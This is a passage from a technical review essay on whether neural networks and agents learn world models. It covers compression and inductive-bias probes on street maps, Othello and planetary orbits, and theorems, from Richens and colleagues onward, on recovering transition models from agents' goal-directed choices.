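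Beckmann and colleagues also reran the compression test on 146 pairs of histories. The network failed on 94 of them, yet in every pair the activations at the end of both histories gave the correct intersection. The failures therefore arose during the continuations, not from representing one state as two. When the researchers kept the histories the same but lengthened the continuations by moving the destination further away, compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The activations still gave the correct intersection at the end of both histories in 99.8% of cases.

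A low compression score can thus have at least two causes. The model may not represent two histories as leading to the same state, or it may do so but lose track of the state before the end of a long continuation. Neither Vafa and colleagues' measure nor their reconstructed map can distinguish these causes, because a network that sometimes gets its position wrong will also produce routes that fit no possible street plan. The random-walk network's internal map appears to be better than its routes suggest.

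This makes the random-walk network a counterexample to the view that unreliable prediction shows the absence of a representation. Despite its accurate internal map, the network is still an unreliable guide to Manhattan. Beckmann and colleagues saw an illegal move on about a quarter of rides with adversarial detours at 75% of turns. Their finding of an accurate map does not automatically extend to the networks trained on shortest routes, which had far lower distinction scores and failed after much milder detours.

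## Whether what was learned carries over to new tasks

Compression and distinction describe a model after training. But people often adapt models to tasks outside their training, and a model that represents a domain should have an advantage there. Suppose a learner finds out that a bell rings after the walk R, R on the line but not after R alone. A learner that tracks the position will also expect the bell after R, stay, R, because that walk ends at 3 too, while one that treats each walk as an unrelated string of letters has no reason to expect it.

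In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, the study that used the line of five positions, Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into a test called an inductive bias probe. Despite the name, the test uses only a network's answers, not its activations. In their best-known result, a network that predicted the orbits of planets almost perfectly could not learn from examples to predict the force that produces them. Two later studies dispute what this failure means.

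### How a learner fills the gaps

Many rules can fit the same few examples, and a learner's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to adopt. Vafa and colleagues start from David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem. Loosely, no learning method does better than another on average if any function could have produced the data. Each method therefore suits some functions better than others, and researchers can find out which by observing how it generalises.

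A domain narrows the possible labellings, because any label that depends only on the state must be the same for all histories that lead to that state. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to label the five positions yes or no, but 2⁹⁵ ways to label the 95 legal histories of five moves. A learner that considers only functions of the position therefore needs five examples, one for each position, while a learner with no preference among labellings needs all 95 histories.

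For the line and for Othello, the researchers toss a coin for each state to give it the label 0 or 1. They fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 histories, each with the label of the state it leads to, and have the copy label other histories. They then start again with new coin tosses, until they have 100 fine-tuned copies. They do not grade the answers for accuracy, because the domain may allow several ways of extending a small sample. Instead they compare the labels that each copy gives to pairs of histories. If D is a fine-tuning sample, m_D the network after fine-tuning on it, and φ(x) the state that history x leads to, the two scores are

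respecting = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

distinguishing = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

Take four histories: R and R, L, R, which end at 2, and R, R and R, stay, R, which end at 3. The learner sees the labels of R and of R, R and has to label all four. Suppose it ignores positions and copies the label of whichever example is closest in length. Both three-move histories then get the label of R, R:

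| Labels of 2 and 3 | R | R, L, R | R, R | R, stay, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two histories that end at 2 match in half of the rows, and the two that end at 3 match in all of them, so the respecting score is 3/4. Four pairs of histories end at different positions. Two of these pairs match in half of the rows and two match in every row, which makes the distinguishing score 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. Other learners would score as follows:

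| Learner | Respecting | Distinguishing |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks the position | 1 | 1/2 |
| Copies the example closest in length | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Always answers 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin for every history | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Even a perfect learner scores only 1/2 for distinguishing, because two different states receive the same label half the time. The published scores are scaled so that a perfect learner gets 1 for both distinguishing and respecting. Random guessing also gets 1 for distinguishing on this scale, so a high distinguishing score means little unless the respecting score is also high.

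### Results on the line and in Othello

The trained networks scored well on lines of two or three positions, but their scores fell as the lines got longer. The table shows the scores for five positions and for Othello, before and after training on next-token prediction.

| Network | Line, respecting | Line, distinguishing | Othello, respecting | Othello, distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346 → 0.574 | 0.749 → 0.803 | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 |
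| LSTM | 0.456 → 0.782 | 0.718 → 0.921 | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.268 → 0.483 | 0.742 → 0.677 | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.260 → 0.571 | 0.771 → 0.866 | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 → 0.617 | 0.785 → 0.864 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 |

Training made every network better at respecting states on the line, but the transformer scored lowest. Unlike the other four networks, it does not have to carry the position forward from move to move, which may be why the position had less influence on what the transformer learned next.

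In Othello, the transformer's respecting score was 0.708 without training on the game and 0.703 after training on 20 million games, while its distinguishing score fell. Taken at face value, these scores suggest that learning to make legal moves had not given the transformer any tendency to use the board when it learned a new task.

Other results in the same study make this hard to accept. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks to report three simpler facts about the board: which colour has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top half or the bottom half, and whether black has more discs along the edges. Earlier training on Othello raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% on the first task, from 85.5% to 96.5% on the second and from 96.7% to 99.6% on the third. It also helped the other four networks on all three tasks. So the networks had learned something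 about the board that the two scores did not measure.

The random labels may explain these results. Changing a single disc produces a new board with an independent label, and most properties of interest in a game don't work this way. A network that stored the board square by square could easily learn to count discs, but it might give similar boards the same label, which would lower its score for distinguishing them. The scores also depend on sample size. With 10 examples instead of 100, the trained transformer scored 0.862 for respecting and 0.363 for distinguishing, and with 500 it scored 0.578 and 0.853.

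Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better scores did better on the three board tasks. They divide the respecting score by 1 minus the distinguishing score, and report that this ratio correlates with accuracy at 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, but they omit the signs. Pooling the trained and untrained networks in their tables gives correlations of almost exactly these sizes, all of them negative, mainly because the untrained RNN has by far the highest ratio and the lowest accuracy on two of the tasks. The respecting score alone rises with accuracy, with correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.8, so it may be more useful than the ratio.

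### Grouping states by their legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that their networks generalised by something coarser than state, grouping states with the same legal next moves. On the line, that would mean treating positions 2, 3 and 4 as one. To test this, they computed the distinguishing score separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. On the line, the transformer scored 0.626 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.710 for pairs with different ones. In Othello, it scored 0.458 and 0.625. All five networks scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves in both domains.

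When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole Othello board, the predicted boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true boards. The networks had apparently recovered just enough of the board to choose a legal move.

However, the grouping is only partial. A learner that grouped states purely by their legal moves would score 0 on pairs that share them, and no network scored close to 0. There is also a theoretical reason to expect networks to learn more than legal moves. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains that an ideal predictor needs all the information from the past that bears on any future token, not just the next one. On the line, it must therefore distinguish positions 2, 3 and 4.

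*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) suggests how both findings could be true. The paper studies small transformers trained on random grid walks that had to reach a fixed endpoint at step 20. In one version, obstacles gave three different positions identical probabilities for the next step but different futures. In every version, a linear function could recover the walker's position and the time from activations in the middle of the network, but activations near the output resembled the probabilities of the next step. If the Othello networks work similarly, a new task that draws mainly on the last layers would rely on activations that group states by their next moves, even though earlier layers distinguished those states.

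### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that acts between any two masses,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law covers tides and cannonballs, about which the ellipses are silent. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would make the same step from Kepler to Newton.

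They simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each and recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token. On new solar systems its predictions had an R² (the share of the variation that predictions account for) above 0.9999. Repeating the planet's last position would already give about 0.998, but the network's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from that method.

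For the inductive bias probe, the researchers replaced the coin tosses with linear functions of the Newtonian state (the relative positions, relative velocities and masses). The fine-tuned networks often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

They also tried a more direct test. They fine-tuned the network on the orbits of our own solar system's eight planets, with the true force given at 1% of the points, and it predicted the remaining forces badly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems, and used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its answers. They ran the search on five samples, which they call galaxies:

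| Galaxy | Fitted law |
|---|---|
| 1 | F ∝ (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The same search found Newton's law all five times when it was run on the predictions of a simple learner that received the true states and predicted each force from the two most similar examples. Vafa and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five formulas describe the answers of one fine-tuned network, and if those answers follow no simple law, a search for short formulas will return a different one each time. The table shows that the network's answers did not follow Newton's law, but it doesn't show that the network had five different laws.

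The comparison was also uneven because the simple learner received the masses as part of the state, while the transformer saw only positions. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so the star's pull on the planet cannot be calculated from the path alone. The researchers partly made up for this by including two labelled moments from each test orbit in the training data. They also scaled the forces in the solar-system test so that the masses did not matter, and the transformer still did badly. When they trained another transformer on pairs of similarly heavy bodies, whose masses can be inferred from their motion, the fitted law was F ∝ m₁/eʳ. This force weakens with distance, as it does under Newton's law, but the formula is different.

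An appendix describes a small test of three general-purpose language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with the strength of the force given at ten of them, and had to predict it at the rest. The models were not told that the numbers were force strengths. Across five solar systems, most of the predictions were poor, and the formulas fitted to them were simpler than the transformer's but still wrong.

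These models could certainly have stated Newton's law if asked, so the test was whether they would recognise an unnamed quantity. In the example prompt, the planet's distance from the sun changes by only about 5%, so drawing a smooth curve through the ten known values would probably have worked well. Some of the errors may therefore have occurred because writing out 450 numbers is difficult. All three models are more than a year old and far weaker than current ones.

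### Kepler's ellipses instead of Newton's forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (not the team that proved the theorems about shortcuts) looked for the causes of the failure in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026). They identified three features of the original training that could have kept the network from learning about forces.

One is the division of coordinates into bins. Each bin begins training with a random list of numbers, called an embedding, so neighbouring bins are no more alike than distant ones. In the published transformer, a linear function could recover a bin's coordinate from its embedding with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds. Experiments with simple waves showed how the problem depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

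1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15.

By this formula, a network with twice as many bins needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. Liu and colleagues think a network with a poor map cannot compute forces, because it needs distances to do so. But embeddings are only a network's first step, and this network's later layers almost certainly had some usable information about where the planets were, because it predicted orbits so well.

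Using coordinates as input avoids the problem but creates another. When a network predicts a long stretch of an orbit, each predicted position becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors grow and the predicted planet may fall into the sun or fly away. The researchers fixed this by adding random noise to the positions during training, which taught the network to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, networks that used coordinates predicted better than networks that used bins, whatever the amount of data.

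Even then, Newtonian forces were not clearly readable from the activations until the researchers limited the context length, the number of past positions the network could use. They tested this on single planets with 100 recorded positions each. With a context of 2, a linear function of the activations predicted the force with an R² of about 0.999, but the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of only about 0.9. With a context of 100, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and about 0.998 for the ellipse. Intermediate context lengths gave intermediate results.

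Liu and colleagues conclude that the short-context network had learned Newton's model and the long-context network had learned Kepler's. The Keplerian network would fit an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continue the curve, while the Newtonian one would use the force to calculate each small change of course. The networks with longer contexts had lower prediction errors despite representing force less accurately. The researchers attribute the lower errors to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise.

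### Whether three positions already give the force

The figure of 0.999 may say less about the network than it seems to. Write r₋, r and r₊ for three successive positions of a planet as vectors from the sun, and Δt for the time between them. For small steps,

r₊ − 2r + r₋ ≈ −GM (r / |r|³) Δt²,

where M is the star's mass. The right-hand side is the force per unit of planetary mass, multiplied by Δt². The left-hand side is a weighted sum of positions. A network with a context of 2 receives r₋ and r as input and has to produce r₊. If a linear function can read all three positions from its activations, then a linear function can also read the approximate force, however the network arrived at its prediction. For a planet in a circular orbit of radius 1 in the data of Liu and colleagues, where Δt = 0.2, the weighted sum gives the force to within 0.4%.

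Estimating the force by subtracting three positions works much less well for elongated orbits. On the most extreme one in the data, the planet passes the sun at a distance of 0.1, moving so fast that it would cover more than eight times that distance in a single step. Subtraction cannot give the force there, so an R² of 0.999 over all the orbits probably involves something more. However, Liu and colleagues also made the force easier to recover by setting GM to 1 in every solar system, so that the force on a planet of unit mass depends only on its current position. A network turns that position into many curved functions, and a weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate almost any smooth function, including the force. An untrained network might do this fairly well. Liu and colleagues do not report results for an untrained network or for the raw positions, so we cannot tell how much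 of the 0.999 comes from learning.

The same doubt applies to the ellipses. Every recorded path covers at least one full orbit, and a planet's average position over a full orbit is offset from the sun in a direction and by a distance that depend on the ellipse. A network that merely averaged its inputs would therefore already contain some of Kepler's geometry. The contrast between the two context lengths is better evidence than either score alone, because each network made different quantities easy to read. But reading those quantities from a network does not show whether the network used them to make its predictions.

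### What fine-tuning does to the network

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object to testing a network by fine-tuning it, because a bad result may mean that fine-tuning destroyed what the network had learned. They repeated the orbit study and tried several ways of extracting the force from the same kind of transformer, using 50 sets of orbits unlike those it was trained on.

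| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear function of the raw input | 0.45 |
| Linear function of the unchanged network's activations | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

During full fine-tuning, information about the planet's speed and its distance from the sun became harder to find in the neurons that changed most, while information about mass remained. Every star had the same mass in Internò and colleagues' copy of the fine-tuning data, and they argue that such uniform examples encouraged the network to discard information about motion. This explanation fits the experiment on our own solar system, but it fits the larger experiment less well because Vafa and colleagues describe drawing those stars' masses from a range of 0.5 to 5 times the sun's.

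Comparing 0.45 with 0.91 provides a control that the study by Liu and colleagues lacked, and it shows that the force was much easier to read from the activations than from the input. It does not fully solve the problem of three positions, because the activations also contain the network's prediction of the next position. Fine-tuning can also mislead in the opposite direction. Internò and colleagues trained networks to simulate a supernova. The networks did this badly, and a linear function of their activations could barely recover the energy. After full fine-tuning the correlation was 0.71, evidently because the networks learned about energy from the fine-tuning examples.

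A defender of the inductive bias probe could accept all these results, because the probe tests how a network handles a new task, and information that disappears after a little more training does not help with a new task. The unchanged transformer may contain information about the force and still have no tendency to use it. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) reports a similar result in networks that had formed a shared representation of cities across several tasks. When fine-tuning introduced new cities, the networks sometimes failed to connect them to that representation, and what they learned about the new cities in one task did not always carry over to others.

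*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) reports that earlier training on permutation tasks could help a network learn a new one from twenty examples, but the benefit depended heavily on the fine-tuning learning rate, which controls how far each example changes the network. A tester who tried only one rate might wrongly conclude that the earlier training had taught the network nothing useful.

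Better representations sometimes lead to better learning. Gupta and Leslie (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, trained transformers on Rubik's Cubes. The more accurately a simple function could read the cube's state from a network's activations, the more the network later improved at solving cubes through reinforcement learning. A model's failure to transfer what it learned is therefore some evidence that it doesn't represent the domain, but weaker evidence if the tester has tried only one way of teaching the new task.

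### The choice of reference model

All these tests compare a network with a model the tester chose in advance. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and would like methods that construct a network's implicit model from its behaviour. The orbit study tested for Newton's model, so a network that used Kepler's would have failed. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the research, Liu argues that such a network still has a world model. People can predict where a thrown ball will land without solving Newton's equations, and several models may do equally well if the only task is predicting planetary motion.

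Kepler's and Newton's models describe a planet with nearly equivalent states. A planet's position and velocity, together with its star's mass, determine its ellipse, its place on the ellipse and its orbital period. Those three, together with the direction of travel, determine the position, velocity and star's mass. So, if the planet's own mass is ignored, two histories lead to the same Newtonian state exactly when they lead to the same Keplerian state. The scores for respecting and distinguishing states depend only on which histories share a state, so they could not distinguish between the two models.

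The difference comes from the choice of new tasks. Vafa and colleagues used linear functions of positions, velocities and masses, which are simple in Newton's terms. The length and orientation of the ellipse are complicated functions of those quantities, but simple in Kepler's terms. A network that generalised in Kepler's terms would learn the ellipse's length and orientation quickly and the force slowly. It would be fairer to train the same network on both kinds of task, but neither reply to the orbit study reports doing this.

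One can still prefer Newton's model because it covers more. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Keyon Vafa says that Kepler's and Newton's models worked about equally well on the original task, but Newton's also extended to new ones. Liu agrees that a purely geometric method would fail for chaotic motion, and proposes training networks on more varied tasks if they are meant to learn Newton's laws. The orbit data did not favour Newton's laws over Kepler's model. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another and placed each planet by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. Every path was therefore an ellipse, and Kepler's model was correct for all 10 million solar systems.

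## Whether reaching goals proves that an agent has a model of its environment

Craik argued that an organism with a model of its surroundings could anticipate what its actions would do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue in the other direction, from what an agent can do to its having a model. They prove that if an agent can reach a wide enough range of goals, an observer can work out from its choices alone what actions do in its environment. The proof covers agents of any design and training, which makes it the strongest argument for a behavioural criterion based on action. How much it supports the criterion depends on how wide the range of goals has to be and on what it means for an agent to contain a model.

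### Environments, goals and failure rates

The theorem covers environments with a transition function P(s′ | s, a), where outcomes may depend on chance. Richens and colleagues assume finitely many states, at least two actions, transition probabilities that never change, and an agent that always sees the true state. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other. The line of five positions qualifies if an agent at either end stays put when it tries to move further. Chess does not qualify, because pawns can't move backwards, but it would if the agent could start a new game. A computer with a command that permanently deletes a file does not qualify either.

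A simple goal is a set of desired states or actions together with a time, which can be now, the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of simple goals to reach in order, and its depth, n, is the length of the list. A composite goal consists of several such lists, and completing any one of them is enough. Its depth is the length of the longest list. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

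The agent is a policy, a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and gives the next action. Its failure rate, δ, compares it with the best possible agent:

P(agent reaches the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible agent reaches the goal)

for every goal up to depth n. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would reach some goal 60% of the time, this agent must reach it at least 54% of the time.

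Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximate transition function P̂ whose errors stay within a known limit. P̂ models what actions do, whereas the M of Li and colleagues models only states.

### The first theorem

Theorem 1 states that the policy of such an agent, for any n above 1, determines estimates of all the transition probabilities that satisfy

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

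For an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate for a transition with probability 0.3 is off by at most √(0.42 / 90), or about 0.068. Since P(1 − P) is never more than 1/4, the error for any transition in that environment is at most 0.075.

The agent need not be very successful. One with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, gives the same precision if it does so for goals up to depth 901. The limit on the error is zero for transitions that are certain or impossible, so an observer could recover the whole transition table of the ordinary line exactly. But for a transition with probability 0.001, the behaviour of the agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is only guaranteed to give an estimate within about 0.005, which is five times the probability itself. A competent agent may therefore have no information about an accident that happens once in a thousand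 attempts.

### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose the line is slippery, so that R takes the agent from 3 to 4 with probability 0.3 and otherwise leaves it at 3. An observer who doesn't know this probability can give the agent a goal that depends on its first move. The agent must first move R or L, then try R at position 3 ten times. If its first move was R, it must reach 4 on at most k of those ten attempts. If its first move was L, it must reach 4 on more than k of them.

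The agent can always get back to 3 for another attempt, and it has no influence over how many attempts succeed. Its only real decision is the first move, which commits it to one half of the goal. The chances of success are as follows:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | L |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | L |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | L |
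| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | R |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | R |

The observer raises k from 0 and notes when the agent changes its first move. An optimal agent changes from L to R at k = 3, and the observer divides 3 by the ten attempts to get an estimate of 0.3. In general, the agent changes its move at the median number of successes, which is always within one of the average.

An imperfect agent may change too early or too late, but δ limits by how much. With δ = 0.1, it can't choose R at k = 2, because 0.383 is less than 90% of 0.617. With δ = 0.4, it can, and the estimate might then be 0.2.

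Each attempt adds two items to the list of subgoals and the first move adds one, so a goal with 50 attempts has depth 101. An agent with δ = 0.1 would have to change at exactly 15 successes out of 50, which gives 0.3 again, so the theorem's limit of 0.068 is looser than necessary in this case. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole transition function. The agent needs to be competent only at the goals the procedure uses, not at every goal up to depth n.

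The agent commits to a choice with its first move, before it has tried anything, so it can't experiment to find the answer first. Any information that move reveals must already have been in the policy.

### An experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. The agents learned from random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. The table shows the average error of the recovered probabilities for some of these lengths and three maximum goal depths.

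| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals helped much more when the agents had more experience. After 500 steps, the agents had a poor model of what actions did, and testing them on deeper goals could not recover knowledge they lacked. At every level of experience and goal depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and Theorem 1 gave no guarantee. The procedure still worked fairly well when the average failure rate was low.

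These errors are hard to judge without a baseline. According to the appendix, they are averages over all combinations of state, action and outcome. The probabilities of an action's 20 outcomes add up to 1, so estimating zero for every transition would then give an average error of 0.05, lower than about half of the published averages. The published averages make more sense if they cover only outcomes that can happen, because the same estimate would then have an average error of at least 0.2.

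The choice of agents limits what the experiment can show. Each agent built an explicit model from its random walk and planned with it. The procedure used only the agents' choices, so its success shows that an observer can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one. For agents trained without a model, the argument depends entirely on the proof.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

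Theorem 2 concerns agents whose goals must come true immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal for every such goal, its policy puts no limit on any transition probability. They consider an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, whatever the probabilities are, so the policy cannot rule out such an environment or reveal its probabilities.

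The policy may still carry some information. If an agent at 3 chooses R when its goal is to be at 4 next, then R is at least as likely to lead there as L or "stay". But this only ranks the actions, and the ranking is the same whether the probabilities are 0.9 for R and 0.1 for each of the others, or 0.002 and 0.001.

The next-token test is a one-step test of this sort, since its only goal is a legal next move. Theorem 2 gives a general reason why high scores on such tests can't show that an agent has a model of transitions, no matter how many positions the tests cover.

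A one-step test can be strong when it asks an agent to predict outcomes, and the theorem does not show otherwise. On the ordinary line, for example, the thirteen answers to where each legal move leads from each position are the transition function. One-step tests are weak when they record the agent's choices instead.

### The good regulator theorem and single goals

An older theorem is famous because it seems to show that success at a single task requires a model. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) considers a regulator that responds to a system in state S with an action R, which together produce an outcome Z. The regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising the entropy H(Z). Conant and Ashby concluded that a brain must form models of its environment to the extent that it is successful and efficient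 at keeping its owner alive.

They proved that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state, so that R = h(S) for some function h. Suppose that in one state a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, with different outcomes. Making the more common outcome even more common would reduce the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore alternate only between actions that lead to the same outcome, and the simplest one uses only one of them.

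Conant and Ashby call h a model because the regulator's actions are the system's states "as seen through a mapping", but h may give the same action for every state. Suppose the agent on the line had a button that always returned it to 3. A regulator that pressed the button every time would make the outcome perfectly predictable, but its behaviour would contain no information about the agent's position or about what L and R do. A good regulator's outcome also need not be desirable. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* repeats an example in which a thermostat counts as a good regulator because it reliably heats a room to 350°F. Conant and Ashby accept that some optimal regulators are not models, but describe them as unnecessarily complex.

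Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a replacement for the original theorem that uses a different notion of model. If an agent can keep itself and its environment within some set of good states, an observer can interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that change consistently with what it senses. However, the observer decides which states are good, and the beliefs may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues accept trivial beliefs because they explain how simple robots can do their jobs with no apparent model. But if trivial beliefs count, the theorem can't distinguish an agent that knows its environment from one that can succeed without knowing it.

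Success at one goal usually reveals something about the environment. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) measure how much an observer learns about the environment from a policy that is optimal for a single reward. If all transition functions are equally likely beforehand, the observer learns a number of bits equal to the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. A transition function for such an environment has 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy provides about one fortieth of a bit for each on average. The observer in Theorem 1 can learn much more because they can change the goal thousands of times and watch how the agent's choices change.

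### Random choices, hidden states and average performance

Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions of Theorem 1. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, first considers agents that choose at random. An agent that tossed a coin for its first move and did everything else right would succeed exactly half the time at the goals in the proof, because the chances of achieving the two halves of each goal add up to 1. Its failure rate would be at most 1/2, but its choices would reveal nothing about the environment's probabilities. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below 1/2 and proves that the estimates still converge on the true probabilities, though with a weaker guarantee. For a probability of 0.3, 50 attempts and δ = 0.1, the error limit is about 0.113 instead of 0.068.

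Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals. "At most 15 successes in 50 attempts" is short in English, but the theorem's formal language requires listing every possible order of successes and failures. Each goal with 50 attempts therefore contains 2⁵⁰ sequences, about 10¹⁵. Cifuentes replaces these with goals that offer only two sequences, one a run of successes and the other a run of failures. On the slippery line, the chance of one success is 0.3, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.343, and the chance of four is 0.240. An optimal agent therefore prefers three failures to one success, and one success to four failures. These two choices alone show that the probability of success lies between about 0.276 and 0.318.

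The extension to partly hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it can never tell where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to true states and have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually complete the required attempts, perhaps without noticing. It needs to know the transition probability only to choose its first move. If the goals referred to what the agent can observe, an agent that always saw the same thing could be optimal without knowing anything about its environment. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result. The theorem evidently depends on how the goals are worded as well as on how hard they are.

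*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only a low average failure rate, which is closer to what a benchmark measures. In fully observed environments, this limits the average error of the estimates, though any single estimate may be badly wrong. For partly hidden environments, the paper replaces the goals with bets on what the agent would observe after a series of actions. If the average failure rate is 2%, at most 3% of all the agent's bets can be wrong bets on events whose probability is at least 75% or at most 25%.

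Such bets also show what an agent has to remember. Suppose the agent on the ordinary line sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It sees that it is in between after the history R and also after the history R, R. If it has to bet on whether L will take it to the left end, it should bet yes after the first history and no after the second. An agent whose memory is the same after both must lose one of the bets. But if all the bets were about a single L, the agent would not need to distinguish 3 from 4, because L leads from either of them to another position in between. Nayebi concludes more generally that a set of tasks forces an agent to make only the distinctions that the tasks test.

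Simple bets of this kind reveal only whether a probability is above or below one half. Nayebi constructs two environments with different probabilities but the same best bets. To recover the probabilities, the tester also offers lotteries with known chances and observes when the agent prefers a lottery to betting on the event. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the typical error is at most 0.05. But a language model may not have winning as a goal, as Herrmann and Levinstein pointed out about bets in general.

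### Containing a model and using one

The conference proceedings list the paper on Theorem 1 as *General agents need world models*, by Richens, Everitt and Abel. The proof shows that the transition function can be computed from the policy. This is weaker than showing that a component inside the agent does the predicting, which "need" and "contain" both suggest. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they have not shown that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan.

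An agent could satisfy the theorem by looking up its moves in an enormous table that lists the best first move for every goal and every position on the slippery line. An observer could then extract the probability that R leads from 3 to 4 by finding the value of k at which a series of entries changes from L to R, although no single entry contains that probability. The same would be true of a large collection of heuristics, if it covered the necessary goals well enough. Theorem 1 therefore does not help to decide between a compact model and a mass of special rules, because anything that produces the right choices satisfies it.

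A comment on *Clarifying the agent like structure problem* argues that for any agent with separate parts for modelling and planning, there is another agent without this separation that eventually arrives at the same plan. If so, observing an agent's final plans cannot show that it has a separate model.

Recovering a model this way has one advantage over reading it from a network's activations. A probe is trained on examples from the domain, so some of the information it finds may come from that training rather than from the network. The procedure of Richens and colleagues is the same for every environment and receives only the agent's choices, so the information can only have come from the agent. Richens and colleagues also suspect that tests that intervene on activations are circular.

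By Yetman's standards, the theorem shows that the policy carries information about the environment. It does not identify an internal state that the agent exploits, or show that such a state causes the agent's behaviour. It also does not meet Li and colleagues' definition, which requires a simple function of the activations, whereas the procedure needs answers to many different goals. Zhu observes that people now use "world model" so broadly that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. Theorem 1 is a complete argument for the behavioural criterion only if representing a domain consists in having the right dispositions.

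Richens and colleagues also conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general agents, meaning one that avoids learning how the environment works. This follows if learning how the environment works only means acquiring information about it. But the conclusion gives developers less reason to build an explicit model than the paper suggests, because a sufficiently general agent trained without one would acquire the same information anyway.

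The theorem does not cover agents that fail at their goals. An agent may know exactly what each action does and still plan badly. Its choices will not then reveal what it knows, though a researcher might find that information in its activations. An agent may also be consistently wrong about its environment. Richens and colleagues show that if its choices are nearly optimal according to its own beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs, whether or not they are true. But this version of the theorem assumes that the agent has a world model.

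### Competence over a whole family of goals

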